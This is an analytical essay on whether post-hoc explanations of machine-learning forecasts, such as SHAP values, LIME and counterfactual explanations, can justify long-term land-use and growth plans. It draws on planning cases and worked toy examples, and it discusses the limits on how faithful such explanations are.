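# Can explanations of black-box predictions justify long-term land-use policy?

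## Land-use plans, predictive models and the argument from explanation

A land-use plan is a public document that sets out what people may build in different parts of a city, county or region. It divides land into classes such as housing, industry, farmland and open space and attaches different rights to each, so one landowner may be allowed to sell a field for housing while a neighbour is not. Planners have long based these divisions partly on forecasts of how many people will arrive, how they will travel and where builders will want land. Some of these forecasts now come from machine-learning models too complicated for anyone to follow, and analysts often publish them with an explanation, computed afterwards, of which inputs mattered most. It is then easy to treat the plan as justified because someone can say why the model predicts what it does.

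### What a plan settles, and for how long

Oregon has unusually explicit rules for long-term land-use planning. Each city there has an urban growth boundary around the land it expects to need over twenty years. Beyond that boundary it may designate urban reserves, which have priority when the boundary next expands. The Oregon Land Conservation and Development Department's *Permanent Administrative Order LCDD 7-2026* (2026), in force since July 2026, requires a reserve to hold between 20 and 30 years' supply of developable land on top of the boundary's twenty, so a designation made now may concern farmland that won't be needed until the 2070s. Under the order, land that already has an exception from farm and forest protection goes into reserves first, and land made up mostly of prime or unique farm soils goes in last. Even modest expansions draw opposition. When Portland's regional council,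 Metro, added about 1,291 acres beside the city of Sherwood in December 2024, the state received ten objections within three weeks, according to Oregon DLCD's *2024 Metro Urban Growth Boundary*.

Other places plan less far ahead. According to a summary by CIH, the professional body for housing, England's new regional strategies should cover 25 years. But the national policy of August 2026 also cut the minimum period for a local plan from 15 years to 10. Spry (2026) reports that 69 per cent of those who answered the government's question on this change opposed it.

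The official horizon understates how long a plan matters, though, because buildings outlast the plan that allowed them. Gallagher, Shertzer and Twinam (2026), in *Zoning and the American Suburb*, reconstructed the zoning maps of Chicago's suburbs from 1921 to 1980 and traced what happened to land that was still empty when zoning began. On average, single-family houses occupy 63 per cent of the land in neighbourhoods that grew up before zoning and 83 per cent in those that grew up under it, while the share for apartments is 18 per cent in the older neighbourhoods and 5 per cent in the newer ones. The division of land into lots also lasts a long time. More than half of the houses built in suburban Cook County in the 1950s stood on lots laid out in the 1920s or before. Inside the city, Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh (2018), in *Zoning and the economic geography of cities*, found that the separation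 of uses under Chicago's first zoning ordinance, of 1923, persists today and is reflected in housing prices.

A council can repeal a zoning map at a single meeting, but it cannot easily undo the streets, lots and houses that resulted from it, and farmland that has been built over is for practical purposes lost. An error in a forecast of next month's bus traffic does little harm, because the operator can correct it the month after. An error in the forecast behind a growth plan may become visible only after people have moved into the houses built under the plan.

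### Where the model comes in

A city might have to decide which of the surrounding farmland to open to building over the next thirty years. Its analysts divide the region into a grid and record features of each cell, such as its slope, soil quality, and distance to the nearest main road and to existing buildings. They also note whether the cell turned from farmland into built-up land between two past dates. They then fit a model to these records, in effect a function *f* that takes a cell's features *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and returns a probability that somebody will develop the cell. Applying *f* to today's farmland produces a map of where building is likely.

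The same map can support opposite policies, and the forecast can't determine which is right. Where the map shows a cluster of high probabilities, one planner will want to build roads and schools ahead of demand, while another will want to protect the good soil from development.

The model *f* counts as interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches each prediction, as with a short scoring rule or a decision tree with a handful of branches. A forest of several hundred trees or a neural network is too complex to follow in this way, so it is a black-box predictor. A black-box predictor need not be secret, since analysts may have every number in the model and still be unable to say why one cell scored higher than its neighbour.

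A post-hoc explanation describes such a model's behaviour. Analysts compute it after training, without changing the model. Two forms matter most for planning. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. The best-known kind, the SHAP value, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the model gives a field east of the city a probability of 0.8. An attribution might assign 0.3 of that to the main road 400 metres away. A counterfactual explanation might be that the probability would have dropped below 0.5 if the road had been two kilometres away. In the report to the council, this easily becomes "road access drives growth in the east", followed by a recommendation to build a road, or to create a new growth area along the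 existing one.

### Rotterdam and Paris

Researchers already apply explained models to long-term land-use questions. In *Optimizing urban agriculture for long-term ecosystem services*, Huan, Nijhuis and Tillie (2025) asked where Rotterdam should put urban farming to get the most ecological benefit from its land up to 2050. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to score each cell's suitability between 0 and 1, and used SHAP values to find which factors influenced the scores. Distance to the railway had the most influence, followed by surface runoff and population density. They then fed the suitability map into a neural network that simulates land-use change, which they ran to 2030 and 2050 under three scenarios. In one, present trends continue; in another, urban farming spreads towards suitable cells; the third adds a ban on urban farming in forests, wetlands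 and other key ecological zones. The scenario with the ban produced the landscapes with the highest estimated monetary value. The paper's text and table give different totals but rank the scenarios the same way. The recommendations include zoning adjustments to safeguard agricultural land.

Huan and colleagues treat the railway's high rank as a finding about farming, on the grounds that trains lower growers' transport costs and good access helps residents take part. The training data do not support that interpretation, because they do not record whether farms prospered or failed. The researchers labelled a sample of locations suitable or unsuitable by applying thresholds to the environmental, transport and social factors, then used the same factors as the model's inputs. A model trained this way can at best recover the thresholds the researchers chose, and the SHAP ranking shows how much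 each factor counted in reproducing the labels. The paper mentions cross-validation without giving a score, but a high score would have shown little more than that decision trees can reproduce a rule.

*Paris as a 15-Minute City* (Molnár, Sidló and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same tools but interprets their output far more carefully. In a 15-minute city, people can reach everyday services in a short walk or cycle ride. The researchers took about 70,000 trip segments from a survey of 3,337 people in the Paris region and counted the schools, shops, clinics and other services near their homes, workplaces and starting points. They then trained boosted trees to predict how long people travelled and by what means. For short, slow trips that people could make on foot or by bicycle, the model predicts less car use where services are dense and more where the traveller owns a car.

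Molnár and colleagues do not treat that as a recommendation to open shops and clinics in the outer suburbs, though a reader easily could. They write that such explanations may help planners form hypotheses but do not by themselves establish what an intervention would do. If a model links scarce cycle lanes to little cycling in a district full of short trips, the district deserves a closer look, but any new lane would still need independent validation. The researchers also recomputed the attributions under different assumptions about which variables come before which. The share credited to nearby services shrank when they placed residents' social characteristics upstream, and they could not tell whether this reflected something about Paris or only the way the method handles correlated inputs.

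Other papers draw stronger conclusions from similar output. *Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity of AI-Driven Traffic Flow Patterns and Land Use Interaction* (2026) presents its SHAP results as "actionable guidance" for land-use and transport priorities. It concludes that better access to transit may raise ridership more than a richer mix of land uses would, because the density of transit stops ranks higher as a predictor of ridership. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) takes an intermediate position, accepting SHAP as faithful enough for screening policies in the aggregate but distinguishing prediction from causation. All these papers use much the same computation but differ on what a reader may infer from it.

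### How far planners use such tools

Most of the AI that planning offices have adopted by 2026 does simpler tasks than forecasting land use. The American Planning Association's *Making Sense of Emerging Practice* describes a database of more than 70 uses, most of them in permitting and development or in transportation, and warns that many pilots and internal tools never become public. In England, the government's Extract tool turns planning documents into digital data. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* estimates that it will save an average council about 255 hours of manual work.

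The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) reports a survey of English councils from the winter of 2024–25, to which a third replied. Of the councils using or exploring AI, 83 per cent had taken up generative tools, 20 per cent predictive ones and 7 per cent simulation, such as digital twins. About a fifth of those that had tried AI in at least one function had tried it in planning and building control. The 20 per cent figure for predictive tools probably overstates their use in land-use forecasting, since the survey described predictive AI mainly in terms of outcomes for individuals, such as the right care pathway for an adult. AI use has grown since, according to *AI in local government* (2026), though many councils still consider themselves at an early stage. *The Urbanism Hour*, a September 2026 event notice from The Academy of Urbanism, draws on more than sixty interviews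 with planners and other built-environment professionals in England and describes the gap between aspiration and practice as considerable.

There are signs that AI is moving into plan-making itself. The American Planning Association's *AI and the Future of Urban Planning* reports that agencies and consultants are experimenting with AI to generate scenarios and automate analysis, and that vendors bring products to market faster than the profession can evaluate them. *Unlocking growth*, an article by the property consultancy Bidwells, reports that a map of small building sites across London, with room for around 850,000 homes, now informs the next London Plan. However, the map is an estimate of capacity, not an explained forecast. Neither the American database nor the English survey counts adopted plans that rest on explained forecasts. Such forecasts are easier to find in journals. *Local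 Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that researchers have applied SHAP to urban expansion and land finance, among other subjects. So for now, the inference from explanation to plan is mostly one that researchers offer to planners.

### Five claims

Anyone who moves from "we can explain the prediction" to "the plan is justified" relies on five claims, usually without spelling them out:

1. The explanation describes the model correctly.
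2. The model predicts well where its makers tested it.
3. It will keep predicting well under the plan.
4. Changing the features that the explanation names would change the outcome.
5. The outcome, and who gains and loses by it, is worth choosing.

For the city and its farmland, the argument depends on five claims. The first is that road distance affects the model's predictions as much as the SHAP values indicate. The second is that the model correctly predicted which fields builders developed in a past decade held out for testing. The third is that its predictions will still be correct in the 2050s, after the plan has changed where people may build. The fourth is that a new road would bring houses to the eastern fields. The fifth is that those houses are worth the loss of the fields, given who gets the houses and who loses the land.

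Each claim can be true even if the next is false. The Paris models of trip duration had an R² of only 0.21 to 0.35 on test data, meaning they accounted for 21% to 35% of the variation in trip duration. Even a flawless explanation of such a model would leave most of that variation unexplained.

Good test scores may not hold in new settings. *Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity of AI-Driven Traffic Flow Patterns and Land Use Interaction* reports that models kept an R² of 0.78 to 0.85 when moved to a city of similar form, but fell to 0.63 when moved to a city of a different form. This result concerns a change of place, not time, so it is only suggestive for a thirty-year plan. It is still relevant because such a plan is meant to give the city a form it has not had before.

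Chicago's zoning illustrates the difference between predicting land use and estimating the effect of zoning. To isolate that effect, Gallagher and colleagues restricted their main analysis to land that nobody had yet subdivided or built on. They also ran the same regression on areas where nearly all the building came before the zoning, and got nearly identical estimates. Zoning could hardly have produced the pattern in those areas, because planners had drawn the zones to fit what already stood there. A forecaster could use the zoning map to predict land use about equally well in both kinds of area, but using the same estimates to infer what a different map would have done would give badly wrong answers in the areas built before zoning.

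The Rotterdam study shows how much a comparison of plans can depend on values from outside the explained model. Huan and colleagues price a hectare of urban agriculture at 707 euros, assuming it is all greenhouse horticulture, and a hectare of urban green or grassland at 4,183 euros. By their table, the scenario with ecological protection is worth about 3 million euros more in 2030 than the one that continues present trends. Gains on ordinary farmland and wetland add up to nearly that amount. The gain on urban agriculture, which is the land use that the suitability model and its SHAP values cover, is about 34,000 euros. Someone who disputed these prices could accept every SHAP value in the paper and still prefer another plan. So could someone who asked which residents would benefit, since a citywide total doesn't show that.

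The claims are also independent in the other direction. Gallagher and colleagues have good evidence about what zoning does to a suburb, the subject of the fourth claim, and they got it from old maps and a carefully chosen comparison, without a black-box model. A city whose SHAP values are wrong may therefore still have a sound plan, but it will need another argument for it.

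## How attributions and counterfactual explanations are computed

Nobody can check a SHAP value by hand against a forecast that adds up hundreds of trees, but a toy model with two yes-or-no features is small enough. Suppose the predicted chance that builders develop a cell depends only on whether it has a main road and a sewer:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.3 × road + 0.2 × sewer + 0.2 × road × sewer

Each feature equals 1 where it is present and 0 where it is absent. The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.2 only in cells that have both. Half of the cells have a road and half have a sewer, independently, so the four kinds of cell are equally common. The model gives 0.1 to a cell with neither feature, 0.3 to one with only a sewer, 0.4 to one with only a road and 0.8 to one with both, so the mean is 0.4. A field with both features therefore scores 0.4 above the mean, and an attribution method has to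 divide that difference between the road and the sewer.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a total among players who achieve more together than apart. The players join one at a time, in some order, and each gets credit for what the total gains on their arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule, with the features as players and the prediction as the total. For feature *i* out of *n*, the formula is

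φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. Each such set is called a coalition, and *s* is the number of features in it. The value function *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the analyst fixes the features in *S* at this cell's values and lets the others vary. The last bracket is therefore the change in the average prediction when feature *i* joins the coalition. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

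For the field with a road and a sewer, the value function has four entries:

| Features fixed at the field's values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Road | 0.60 |
| Sewer | 0.55 |
| Road and sewer | 0.80 |

If the road comes first, it raises the average prediction from 0.40 to 0.60, a gain of 0.20. If it comes after the sewer, it raises the prediction from 0.55 to 0.80, a gain of 0.25. The road's SHAP value is the mean of the two gains, 0.225. The sewer adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the prediction for this field and the average prediction.

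That mean, the entry for "none", is the baseline for every SHAP value. A cell with a road but no sewer has a prediction of 0.4, the same as the mean, but its SHAP values are +0.175 for the road and −0.175 for the missing sewer. To rank features over a whole map, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values across cells, which here gives 0.20 for the road and 0.15 for the sewer.

The usual argument for this rule is Shapley's proof that only his formula satisfies four conditions, which are listed in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026). The values must add up to the total. Two players who always contribute the same must get the same value, and a player who never contributes anything must get zero. In a weighted sum of several games, each player's value must be the same weighted sum of that player's values in the separate games.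 Lundberg and Lee gave a different list for machine learning and claimed that the equal-treatment condition followed from the others. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, so the condition has to stay on the list, but the formula doesn't change.

An exact calculation evaluates the value function for all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. The toy model has only four coalitions, but a model with 15 features has 32,768, so most software approximates the attributions. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them by weighted regression on a sample of coalitions and works for any model. Tree SHAP is much faster but works only for models made of decision trees.

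### What stands in for the missing features

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to fill in values for the features outside the coalition. In the table above, the entry for "road" averages over the sewer values of all cells, with or without a road. The alternative is to average only over cells that share the values already fixed, in this case cells with a road. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call these the marginal and the conditional value function, and note that they agree only when features are independent. Features are independent in the toy model, but in a real region roads and sewers tend to occur in the same places.

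To see how much the choice can matter, add a third column to the data, for street lighting, and let every cell with a road have lighting and no other cell have it. The model ignores this column, so its predictions don't change. The SHAP values for the same field now depend on the averaging:

| Feature | Average over all cells | Average over similar cells |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.225 | 0.108 |
| Sewer | 0.175 | 0.183 |
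| Street lighting | 0 | 0.108 |

The second method splits the credit between lighting and road, because anyone who knows that a cell has lighting can infer that it has a road. The sewer then ranks first, although the model hasn't changed.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in medical data. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten variables, but the conditional method also gave the other seven non-zero values. They also describe a problem that would affect any dataset of measured distances. If no other case has exactly the same value on any feature, fixing a single feature leaves only the case itself to average over, and every feature receives the same attribution. The analyst has to decide how close two values must be to count as similar, and the results change with that decision. They conclude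 that the uniqueness proof does not single out one attribution method, because it fixes the formula only for a given value function.

Averaging over all cells also has a drawback, because it feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a lit field without a road. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. An analyst who wants to know which inputs the model uses has reason to average over all cells, because lighting, which the model does not use, then gets zero. An analyst more interested in what the features reveal about each other and about the prediction has reason to average over similar cells. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average, but one of their shortcuts for computing it assumes independent features, which amounts to averaging over all cells. A planning study that reports "SHAP values" without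 further detail may therefore have used either average.

### Why removing the road matters more than its SHAP value

Removing the field's road lowers its prediction from 0.8 to 0.3. This drop of 0.5 is more than twice the road's SHAP value of 0.225, but both figures are correct.

The choice of baseline accounts for 0.175 of the gap of 0.275. SHAP compares the field with the average cell, and half of all cells already have a road. If an analyst instead compared the field with a single reference cell that has neither road nor sewer, the difference to divide up would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the same formula would give 0.4 to the road and 0.3 to the sewer.

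The remaining 0.1 comes from the interaction. Removing the road loses the whole bonus of 0.2 for having both features, whereas the Shapley rule splits that bonus equally between the road and the sewer. Removing the sewer instead would also lose the whole bonus, and would lower the prediction by 0.4 in total. The effects of the two removals add up to 0.9, which is more than the prediction, because each includes the full interaction. Shapley values avoid this double counting, but a feature's Shapley value does not measure how much the prediction would change if that feature were removed. A councillor who took 0.225 as the amount the prediction would fall without the road would underestimate the fall by more than half.

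### LIME

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one case with a formula simple enough to read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off. They run the black-box model on every copy and give more weight to the copies that resemble the original. Then they fit a linear formula with only a few features to the results by minimising the weighted squared error, and its coefficients are the explanation. For the toy field, suppose that the copies cover all four combinations evenly and that "off" means no road or no sewer. The road's coefficient is 0.4 if all copies count almost equally, and it approaches 0.5 as the weight shifts to the closest copies. The user chooses how strongly to favour close copies, and that choice affects the explanation. Ribeiro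 and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits well if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies. Lundberg and Lee later showed that one particular set of weights makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses those weights.

### GeoShapley, with location as one contributor

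Models of land and housing often include a cell's coordinates, because places differ in ways that the other columns miss. Ordinary SHAP treats the two coordinates as separate players. It might give the east–west coordinate +0.05 and the north–south coordinate −0.02, which tells a planner little, since nobody can be at an easting without also being at a northing. Li (2023), in *GeoShapley*, lets the coordinates join a coalition only together. The method also separates out the interactions between location and the other features, so that a prediction becomes a sum of four parts:

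prediction = baseline + effect of location + effects of the other features + interactions of location with each of them

The interaction part captures cases where a feature affects the prediction more in one district than in another. In a growth model, it could show that a main road adds more to the predicted chance of development on the edge of the city than thirty kilometres out.

Li tried the method on 16,581 house sales around Seattle, using a boosted-tree model with eight features of the house and two coordinates. Location mattered more than any other feature. Relative to a baseline price of about $431,000, location lowered the predicted price by up to 43 per cent or raised it by up to 123 per cent. The interactions were weaker, though in a few neighbourhoods, such as Queen Anne and Capitol Hill, the model associated older houses with higher prices.

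Li attributes the location pattern to nearby employers, public transport, school districts and zoning that permits only single-family houses in much of Seattle. That is plausible, but the model includes none of these as variables. The value for location combines everything that varies from place to place and has no column of its own in the data, so GeoShapley cannot divide the 123 per cent between good schools and restrictive zoning. This is a serious gap for planners, because zoning is the factor that a plan can change.

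Li also tested GeoShapley on artificial data generated from a known formula. Applied directly to that formula, it recovered every spatial effect exactly. Applied to models trained on the data, it gave nearly correct estimates of the effects for a neural network and noisy ones for a random forest, so how well the explanation described the underlying process depended on how well the model had learned it.

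### Counterfactual explanations as a search

A counterfactual explanation does not divide up a prediction at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had in mind people who face an automated decision, such as an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered case *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

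λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the actual case and *y*′ is the output the user would like to see. The first term penalises altered cases whose output misses that target. The second term is the distance between the altered case and the original, so it penalises large changes. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

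The explanation a user reads depends largely on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data, and adding up the results. A change of 500 metres in road distance then counts for little in a region where such distances vary by many kilometres. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. In a test on law students, the researchers looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Using a plain squared distance raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Using the weighted distance left the student's grades unchanged and raised the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

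This weighting does not always work for land-use data. It divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless exactly half the cells have it. For a feature such as whether a cell has sewers, an analyst would usually have to choose another weight.

In the toy model exactly half the cells have each feature, so the formula works. Suppose the planner asks what would have taken the field's score below 0.5. Removing the road lowers it to 0.3 and removing the sewer lowers it to 0.4, and the two altered fields are equally far from the original. "The score would have been below 0.5 without the road" is a correct counterfactual explanation, and so is the same sentence about the sewer. A report that gives only one leaves the impression that the other feature did not matter. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues,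 2025) proves limits on what either kind of explanation reveals about complex models. It also notes that SHAP values are unique for a given model and case, while counterfactuals need not be. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and warn that a feature's absence from one is no evidence that the model ignored it.

In the loan example, a change in the model's output changes the decision if the bank follows its model. A growth forecast doesn't have this direct effect on farmland, because builders decide whether to develop it and may never have seen the model.

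### Redesigning a park with both methods

In *An AI-driven framework for rapid and localized optimizations of urban open spaces*, Eshraghi, Nikkhah Dehnavi and colleagues (2025) use SHAP to identify which layout features matter and counterfactuals to decide which to change. They generated 1,152 city blocks modelled on Tehran, each with a park among buildings of three to ten floors. A simulation program calculated how much sky is visible from the park and how well people can see the park from the surrounding windows. They then trained boosted trees to predict both results from the layout. On blocks held out for testing, the model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in visible sky and put 85 per cent of cases in the correct one of three classes of park visibility.

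According to the SHAP values, visible sky depends most on the park's area, the buildings' width and the heights of the buildings to the east and west. Visibility from the windows depends most on the distance to the building on the south side. The researchers wanted modest changes to existing places, so they held the park's area and the buildings' width fixed and let the counterfactual search alter only heights and distances. The search therefore could not propose changes to two of the features that ranked as most important for visible sky.

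The search produced five proposals for each of ten layouts. In one layout that the paper describes in detail, a proposal takes two storeys off the western building and adds four to the north-western one, which increases visible sky by 2 percentage points. Another adds four storeys to the eastern building and takes four off the western one, for a gain of 9 points. The second proposal makes the eastern building taller even though the SHAP results associate taller eastern buildings with less sky. This is possible because the method requires only that the changes reach the target together, not that each one helps.

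Eshraghi and colleagues then ran the proposals through the original simulation. The average error for the ten layouts was between about 4 and 6 per cent, so a predicted gain of 2 points is too small to rely on. The search took about a minute, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated trial and selection. That comparison leaves out the time spent simulating the training blocks. In the detailed example, the text gives the initial visible sky as 68 per cent but the table gives 48, and two of the proposals remove six and seven storeys from a building that the table lists as having five.

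The check against the simulation is a strength of the study. Visible sky follows from geometry, so a program can calculate how much sky would be visible if a building were shorter. A city has no comparable program for calculating whether a field would stay empty without its road.

### The question each method answers

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, propose treating an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. People can use a statistic safely if they know which question it answers. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer a clear question, namely which change would have produced a different prediction. They think feature attributions do not meet it, because all of them are supposed to show which features are "important"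 but they often disagree about the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. In the toy field, for example, the road has received values of 0.108, 0.225, 0.4 and nearly 0.5 from one unchanged model.

The disagreement is easier to live with if each number comes with its own question:

| Method | Question | Answer for the road in the toy field |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaging over all cells | How much does fixing this feature at the cell's value shift the average prediction, over all orders of fixing features, if the rest vary as they do across all cells? | 0.225 |
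| SHAP, averaging over similar cells | How much does learning this feature's value shift the prediction one would expect, over all orders of learning the features? | 0.225, or 0.108 once street lighting is in the data |
| LIME | What coefficient does the feature have in the simple formula that best imitates the model near this cell? | Between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the neighbourhood |
| GeoShapley | How much does the cell's location as a whole shift the prediction, and how does location alter the effect of each other feature? | None, as the model has no coordinates |
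| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change to the inputs, by a chosen distance, that would give the desired output? | Remove it, or remove the sewer instead |

An analyst can answer all of these questions using only the model and a file of cell features. The calculation does not use the record of which fields builders later developed, so the answers for a given model would be the same even if all its forecasts had turned out wrong.

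## Whether an explanation describes the model correctly

The first of the five claims is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. If councillors read in a report that the main road accounts for much of a field's score, the model must respond to the road in the way they will understand that statement.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model has no single true reason for a prediction. There are many facts about how the model behaves, and a number that captures one of them may be badly wrong about another. For example, the toy field's SHAP values would be badly wrong about the effect of removing the road.

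### Measuring faithfulness

The cleanest test uses a model whose workings the tester already knows, as when Li applied GeoShapley to artificial data from a known formula. Analysts of a real growth model have no known answer to check the explanation against, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Another test, Remove and Retrain, deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, trains the model again and measures how much accuracy falls. This requires access to the training process, and the new model may not need the deleted features. In the earlier dataset where every road has street lighting, a model retrained without the road column could use the lighting instead and lose no accuracy, although the original model relied on the road column.

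Analysts can also measure how closely an explanation matches the model's output on slightly altered copies of the case, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for LIME, or check whether the explanation is consistent. It shouldn't change completely when the field's slope changes by a fraction of a degree, and if it lists the road as necessary for a high score, removing the road should lower the score. These checks can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the model. Bordt and colleagues think such checks cannot settle which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, because there is no independent record of the right answer.

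Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a knowledgeable person expects. Huan and colleagues gave sensible reasons why railways should matter to urban farms in Rotterdam, and those reasons would have been just as sensible if the model had ignored railways. A faithful explanation can still be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that merely repeats the prediction. "The field scores 0.8 because the model gives it 0.8" is faithful, but nobody learns anything from it. They therefore ask whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it narrows down what the model could be.

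### One attribution, opposite models

Planners usually want to know what the model would predict if something about a field were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attributions, including SHAP values, cannot reliably answer this question. A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose four models use only the distance to the main road, five distances are equally common, and the field is 1 km from the road.

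| Distance to the main road | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 km (the field) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 km | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 km | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 km | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| SHAP value for the field | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

When a model has a single feature, the SHAP value is the field's prediction minus the average prediction. Moving the road 500 metres closer raises the field's score in model A, lowers it in model B and makes no difference in model C, but the SHAP value is 0.2 in all three. Model D behaves exactly like model A near the field, but its SHAP value is negative because its predictions for distant cells are high.

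The theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness is Shapley's condition that the values add up to the total, which here is the prediction minus the baseline average. Linearity applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions when it averages over all cells. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline case to the actual one. When a model is such a sum, the two conditions imply that a feature's attribution equals its function's value for this case minus that function's average over the baseline. The last row of the table gives this number.

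Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the planner's question as a statistical test. The planner sees only the attributions and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near the field, for instance whether a nearer road raises the score or lowers it. Call "raises" the null hypothesis. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting it, taking the worst case among all models in which a nearer road raises the score. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, in the worst case among all models in which a nearer road lowers the score. The theorem states that

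specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "lowers" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of interpreting the attributions can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

Models A and B show why, because a planner who sees only the value 0.2 cannot tell them apart. If she answers "raises" with probability *p*, she is right about model A with probability *p* and about model B with probability 1 − *p*. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two kinds of behaviour. It fixes how the model behaves near the case, extends the model in straight lines further out, and then tilts one of those lines until the average prediction produces the desired attribution.

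This works only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, though one training example there is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include the constructed ones. Common ReLU neural networks qualify, because their output consists of flat pieces joined together and a network of reasonable size can reproduce any such shape. A linear model cannot bend, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Forests and boosted trees, which most of the planning studies use, produce steps instead of slopes, so they do not strictly meet the condition either. But the models in the table can be built from steps alone, so trees can have the same problem. The theorem covers neither LIME nor SHAP values that average over similar cells, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for those SHAP values.

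### From the worst case to ordinary models

Models B and D would be strange models of urban growth, so one could object that the theorem concerns the worst case and that training on real data usually produces better-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not rule this out, and offer two kinds of evidence about more ordinary cases.

The first is a family of very simple models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with the number *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Take *n* = 2, a case at *x* = 1, and a baseline in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages ½. The model's slope at the case is 2*a* − 1, so the prediction rises with *x* whenever *a* is above ½. The attribution is *a*/2 − 1, which is positive only when *a* is above 2. For any *a* between ½ and 2, the attribution is negative although the prediction is rising, and about 29 per cent of random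 draws fall in that range. For the whole family, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time and less than half of the time. (The proof needs a baseline that averages 0, a condition missing from the formal statement.)

The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and the ages of shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. To find out how a network behaved, they made 20 copies of an example, varied one feature across the copies by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. They then tested how well the attributions alone could predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, a question known as recourse. They also tested how well the attributions could predict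 whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which is a test for spurious features.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at or near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did so on the images.

Part of this failure probably comes from the interpretation of SHAP values in the recourse test, where a high positive value counts as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This interpretation would often fail even for a linear model whose output rises with the feature, because the SHAP value is negative wherever the feature is below its average. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum, which rules out this problem. Someone who knows that a model is linear can recover the slope exactly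 by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average.

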